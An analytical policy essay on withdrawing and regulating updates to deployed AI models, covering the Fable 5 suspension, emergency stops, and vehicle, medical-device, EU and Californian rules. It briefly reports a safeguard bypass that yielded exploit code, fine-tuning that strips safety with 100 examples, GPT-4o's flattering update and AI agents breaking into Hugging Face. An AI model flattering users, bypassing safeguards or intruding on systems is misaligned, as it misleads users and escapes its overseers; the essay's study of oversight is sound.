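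OpenAI could reverse its decision within days because it still had GPT-4o and could serve it. The complaints were good evidence that people relied on the model, but they didn't show that it was safer or better for them. A harmful model is harder to withdraw when users are attached to it. Notice and a period of overlap make sense when an operator retires a model for ordinary reasons, but they may not be possible in an emergency.

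### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had very little notice when it withdrew Claude Fable 5. It released the model on 9 June 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model that had fewer safeguards and was meant for a small group of trusted partners. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, it received a US government order to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

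The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger was small. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same code.

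Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable's users get a notice and an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic fixed forward with this filter, but the filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable on 1 July, about 18 days after disabling it. Bove (2026) confirms that Fable returned worldwide in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

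Most of the public evidence about the danger comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in getting its product back. Researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extremely strong. But the order is unpublished, as Perez notes, and the government disclosed no specific finding, so outsiders can't judge whether the suspension was justified.

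The order applied to only some users, but everyone lost access because the company couldn't separate those users from the rest. A developer that can restrict a model by customer, country or function has more choices in an emergency than one that can only turn it off.

### Who may order a withdrawal, and on what evidence?

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that a developer decide in advance which events trigger a restriction and who may order it. In their hypothetical example, the manager of a round-the-clock security team takes the matter to the company's head of information security. They also point out that a developer that withdraws a model can lose money and damage its reputation, and that competitors that do nothing may gain. This is an argument for giving somebody outside the company the power to order a withdrawal.

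Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It argued that the standard applied to Fable would stop almost all new releases, because no developer can prevent every narrow way around its safeguards. To help set a better threshold, it is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores a way around the safeguards on four questions:

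- How much more can an attacker do with it than with existing tools?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can others find it?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would score low on the first question. The scale would make such disputes easier to settle, though the companies drafting it would also be subject to it. It also covers only deliberate misuse, so it wouldn't help an operator decide whether to withdraw a model that has become slightly worse at stopping for people.

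*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes certificates that an authority could suspend or revoke. The grounds would include a serious incident, inaccurate evidence or a change that takes the system beyond its approved scope. A public log would show each decision to operators, insurers and regulators at the same time.

Few existing AI rules cover how to stop a system. Perez surveyed forty legal and policy instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven have binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully sets out how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may resume.

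Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept in the analysis, the models found no sign that anyone had stopped the system. Some reports may not mention a stop that did happen, so the true share could be lower. Where someone could have stopped the system but nobody did, cases of physical harm and cases involving AI agents mostly lacked the technical means, while cases of harm to information, the economy or society mostly lacked legal or institutional authority.

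Giving people the authority to stop a robot does not ensure that they will use it. Perez describes a man who became caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. People walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button, although anyone was allowed to. The robots' operator should therefore give particular people the duty to act. Anyone can stop the robot in front of them, a site manager can stop a warehouse, and the engineer on duty can slow down or roll back the whole fleet without asking permission. The engineer needs only reasonable suspicion, because a mistaken rollback usually loses a few days of improvements.

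Suspending the whole fleet is a bigger step, since a hospital may depend on robots to deliver medicine. The operator might require a second person to agree, unless someone has already been hurt. Even one person is too slow to stop an agent that can delete thousands of files in a minute. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* requires detection and intervention to be faster than the system's own safety-relevant actions, so such an agent needs an automatic stop.

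Restarting an update should take stronger evidence than stopping it. The engineer who ordered the rollback may be under pressure to end it, so somebody else should approve the restart, after tests have reproduced the fault and shown that the corrected version doesn't have it. The corrected version should go to a canary group first, even if customers are impatient to have the update back.

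## When does an update need a regulator's approval or a report?

Suppose version 12 of the robots' package causes 10 incidents a day, and version 13 fixes the fault. If a regulator must approve every update and takes 60 days, about 600 incidents will happen while it reviews the fix. If the regulator must approve only the first version, the maker can later replace every weight, and the robots may run a model that no outsider has examined.

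Some existing rules require approval only for changes above a threshold, some let a developer agree on future changes with the regulator in advance, and others require a report once something has gone wrong.

### Vehicles

In Europe and many other places, an authority has to approve each type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) extends this system, called type approval, to software updates for cars, lorries, trailers and tractors. The maker needs a software update management system, meaning procedures for recording, checking and delivering updates. According to the software company itemis, the maker then has to assess whether each update affects the existing approval or requires an extension. This applies to updates that a workshop installs by cable as well as to remote ones.

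Suppose an update changes how a car's emergency brakes recognise pedestrians. If it affects what the authority approved, the maker has to apply to extend the approval. But if the approval tests take place on a dry track in daylight, they won't reveal that the new version reacts more slowly in heavy rain. The testing company UL explains that the rules also require that a vehicle can return to its previous state when an update fails. Like the robots' automatic rollback, this helps only when the installation itself fails.

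The United States has no type approval for cars, so makers certify their own vehicles and can send out updates without a regulator's approval. If they find a safety defect, they have five working days to tell NHTSA, and must notify owners and provide a free remedy, which can be a remote update, as in the Tesla and Waymo recalls. A maker that fixes a defect without announcing it still has these duties. In October 2021, NHTSA asked Tesla why it had sent out an update to help Autopilot recognise emergency lights without issuing a recall.

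In a 1975 case about truck wheels, a federal appeals court ruled that a significant number of failures in normal use is enough to show a defect, even if most vehicles are unaffected. The court said that number depends partly on how important the part is to safety. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the 12 citations behind its recall came to roughly one per 1.2 million miles. Recalls can therefore cover very rare faults. However, each citation was for passing a stopped school bus, which a camera can record. If an update made cars stop 2 centimetres closer to people, no single stop would look like a failure.

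### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale. A maker generally has to apply again when a software change could significantly alter the device's safety or effectiveness, according to McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*. A maker that retrains its model every few months could therefore have to keep applying.

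The FDA accepts a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended modifications to a device, sets out how the maker will develop, test and install them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The agency reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then release any change the plan covers without a new application, as Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains. The FDA's current advice is in its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

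Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans of adults. Its plan allows retraining on scans from new types of scanner. A retrained version must find at least 95% of the bleeds in a fixed set of 400 scans that each show one, and raise no more false alarms than before. The share of bleeds it finds must not fall by more than 2 percentage points in any age group.

- A retrained version finds 384 of the 400 bleeds (96%), raises fewer false alarms and does at least as well in every age group. This change is inside the plan, so the company can release it.
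- The company then trains the software to examine children's scans too. This is outside the plan because it changes whom the device is for. The company has to apply again, however well the new version does in tests.

The FDA approves the release gate before the update exists. This works well if the gate measures the right things with enough data. For example, if only 40 of the 400 bleeds are in people over 80, one more missed bleed lowers the detection rate for that group by 2.5 points. The company would breach its limit because of a single scan, and it could also easily miss a real loss of 2 points.

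### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also lets developers plan changes in advance. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment, education or medical devices. Before selling one, the provider has to complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets those requirements.

Under the EU AI Act, a system that undergoes a "substantial modification" counts as a new system and needs a new assessment. A change is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Recital 128, in the Act's preamble, gives a new operating system as an example. It exempts changes in systems that continue to learn after release if the provider determined those changes in advance and assessed them.

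For most uses on the Act's own high-risk list, including recruitment, providers carry out the assessment themselves. They can therefore approve their own plans for future changes, whereas the American maker of medical software needs the FDA to agree. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that this first assessment gives providers a strategic choice, because the more changes they include, the fewer they have to reassess later. (CERRE is a research centre, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the project.)

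#### Small changes and connected systems

One of CERRE's examples comes close to an aggregate regression. An employer regularly retrains a recruitment model on the last twelve months of applications, and the results shift slightly between demographic groups. This could affect compliance, because the Act's requirements cover accuracy and the quality of training data. But retraining is also routine maintenance, and the Act sets no numerical threshold that separates routine maintenance from a change that affects compliance.

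In another example, a hospital uses several AI systems from different companies. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first company recalibrates its model under a plan it has already declared, so the change probably isn't a substantial modification. If the new version puts 12% of patients in the high-risk class instead of 20%, then in a hospital with 10,000 operations a year, 800 patients a year will have less sensitive alarms, although nobody has changed the alarm system. CERRE points out that the Act doesn't make clear where the modification took place or who is responsible for it.

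#### Can a provider run a canary test first?

The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. If a provider sends a retrained recruitment model to 1% of its customers, a regulator might regard this as deploying a modified system. The provider could then need a new conformity assessment before it had any results from those customers, which may be the best evidence about the update.

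Developers can test high-risk systems on real people through a special route that requires a testing plan, registration, official oversight and the informed consent of the people affected. CERRE finds no equivalent for general-purpose models, which developers often compare in A/B tests. Regulators should probably clarify soon how the rules apply to such tests, because a strict reading would discourage staged rollouts.

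#### Postponed dates and older systems

The EU has delayed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly after that date.

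This gives providers a reason to leave old systems alone. Suppose a company has a recruitment model from 2026 that sometimes misreads foreign qualifications. If fixing the error takes a significant redesign, the company also has to meet all the high-risk requirements, so it may prefer a small patch or no fix.

#### Monitoring and incidents

Providers of high-risk systems must also collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after release. They must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or sooner in the most serious cases. A serious incident is one that leads directly or indirectly to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

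Discrimination is the clearest case in which an aggregate regression might qualify. Suppose that after retraining, a recruitment model shortlists 18% of women instead of 20%, while still shortlisting 20% of equally qualified men. Among 50,000 female applicants, 1,000 fewer reach the shortlist. No rejected woman can tell from her own result that anything has changed, but the overall rates may be evidence of unlawful discrimination.

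### Security updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of hardware and software that users install or operate themselves, so it would apply to the robots. Software that runs on the developer's servers is usually outside its scope, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Most of the Act's duties would therefore not apply to a hosted model, even one with the same weights as a model on the robots.

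Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Makers will have to fix security flaws without delay and support a product for at least five years, unless people are likely to use it for less time. Where technically feasible, they will also have to release security fixes separately from new functions, according to the annex on cyberresilienceact.eu. This is simple for a flaw in the robots' network software. But if strangers can get the model to ignore its instructions, the maker may have to retrain it, which may change its other behaviour too. A separate filter is easier to release on its own, though it may fix less of the problem.

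A maker needs a new conformity assessment if an update is a "substantial modification", meaning that it changes the product's purpose or significantly alters its security risks. A new feature may alter those risks by giving attackers another way in. Even a security update can be a substantial modification, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. The maker doesn't have to repeat tests on parts the change doesn't affect, Orrick notes. This saves work in ordinary software but is hard to apply to new weights, which may affect everything the model does.

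The reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes a 24-hour deadline for reporting serious security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting. A robot that becomes slightly worse at stopping for people has a safety fault but not necessarily a security flaw, so these duties probably wouldn't apply to it. The EU's new Machinery Regulation may matter more to the robot maker. CERRE notes that it applies from January 2027 and has its own, similar definition of a substantial modification.

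### Frontier models

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, but they don't need approval for the release. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report.

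The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer explains in its published safety framework how it decides whether a model has been. Suppose one company counts only versions with new dangerous abilities, and another counts every version with new weights. An update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter people might then require a report from the second company but not from the first. Changes to a system prompt might not count at either company.

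New York's RAISE Act uses the same phrase, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* shows. It also leaves the criteria to the developer's framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. It differs in letting a new state office make detailed rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. That office might be able to set a common threshold without a new law.

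#### General-purpose models in Europe

The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, explains how developers of the most capable ones can meet their safety duties. Developers who follow the code send the European Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. They have to update the report if those reasons no longer hold, for example because further training or new tools have changed what the model can do. For the most capable models on the market, the code generally expects an update at least every six months. These rules are a better test for gradual change than asking whether any one version is substantially different, though the developer still makes the first judgement.

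A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes responsible as a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. Under the Commission's guidelines, an indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third as much computing power as training the original model. Below that threshold, neither the guidelines nor the Act specify who must ensure that the modified model complies, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025).

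The computing power used to update a model is a poor measure of how much safety the update removes. Guo and colleagues made small models comply with most harmful requests by training them on only 100 harmless examples, which takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the models originally.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, and some of them covered how developers monitor their models in use, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

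### Would an aggregate regression count?

Suppose again that an update raises the hosted assistant's rate of harmful responses from 1 to 2 per 10,000, which adds 10,000 harmful responses a day. The table shows how each set of rules would apply to such a regression in a product it covers. The answers are interpretations, since there seems to be no official ruling on such a case.

| Rules | Before release | After release |
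|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 | Approval only if the update affects the type approval | Other vehicle safety rules apply |
| US recall law | Nothing | A recall if the change creates an unreasonable safety risk |
| FDA change control plans | Nothing new if the update is inside the plan | A report if the device may have contributed to a death or serious injury |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | New assessment if the change was unplanned and affects compliance or purpose | A report if it leads to one of the listed harms |
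| Cyber Resilience Act | New assessment if security risks change significantly | A report only for a serious security incident or an exploited flaw |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | A transparency report if the developer considers the change substantial | Probably nothing |
| EU code of practice | An updated report if the reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold | A report if the model is linked to serious harm |

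California's law is the clearest example of a reporting threshold that separate small harms can't reach, however many there are. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. One kind of incident is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a worse model contributed to one extra death a week, the total would pass 50 within a year without meeting this definition. The other kinds involve stolen or altered weights, loss of control, or a model that deceives its developer.

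It can be unclear whether even a conspicuous event must be reported, and a slight rise in a rate would be much harder to classify. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) suggests that OpenAI reported an incident without having to.

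Reporting deadlines usually start when the developer learns of a problem. A developer that compares 235,000 responses from each version may find that harm has doubled, and may then have to report it, but one that tests only 1,000 responses will probably find nothing. Rules that require developers to report problems therefore also need to require them to look for problems, as the AI Act's rules on monitoring high-risk systems do.

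### How strict should the rules be?

The main argument for stricter duties is that developers often can't judge their own updates well. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users to have only small effects, and released it despite some testers' doubts. Under rules that cover only substantial changes, a developer who expected small effects would have no reason to involve a regulator.

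Small changes can also add up. Suppose a company may release a new version of its brain scan software if the share of bleeds it detects is at most 1 percentage point lower than the previous version's. Five updates that each lower the share by 0.8 points would leave it 4 points below that of the version the regulator approved. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates has become a substantial modification. A simpler rule would be to compare every new version with both its predecessor and the approved version.

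CERRE, however, argues that a broad definition would discourage developers from improving their systems, because each improvement could require another assessment. The paper's corporate supporters would benefit from a narrow definition, but the argument is still good. How much harm a broad definition does depends mainly on how long a review takes and how many bad updates it stops.

Suppose the robot maker releases 12 updates a year. Six of them each fix a fault that causes one incident a day. Another introduces a fault that causes 10 incidents a day for 30 days, until the maker withdraws the update. If every review takes 60 days, delaying the six fixes leads to 360 incidents, which is more than the 300 that even a perfect review would prevent. If every review takes 14 days, the delay leads to 84 incidents, so review is worthwhile if it has more than a 28% chance of stopping the bad update.

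An outside review before any use probably wouldn't have a very good chance of catching a regression that shows up only in aggregate, because the reviewer would mostly be using the same kinds of tests the developer has already run. A regulator could do better by examining the canary results before the update goes to everyone. Urgent fixes would still need an exception, so that they can be released first and reviewed afterwards.

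Developers have had some success in resisting outside checks. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The same round of changes raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

A less burdensome rule would require developers to tell the regulator about every change and regularly report measured rates of harm, with margins of error. Developers could reasonably object that such figures reveal trade secrets and make the companies that measure most carefully look the worst. The regulator could keep the reports confidential, as California does with incident reports. It could also compare each model's rates only with those of the same developer's earlier versions, since two companies' classifiers may count different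 things as harmful.
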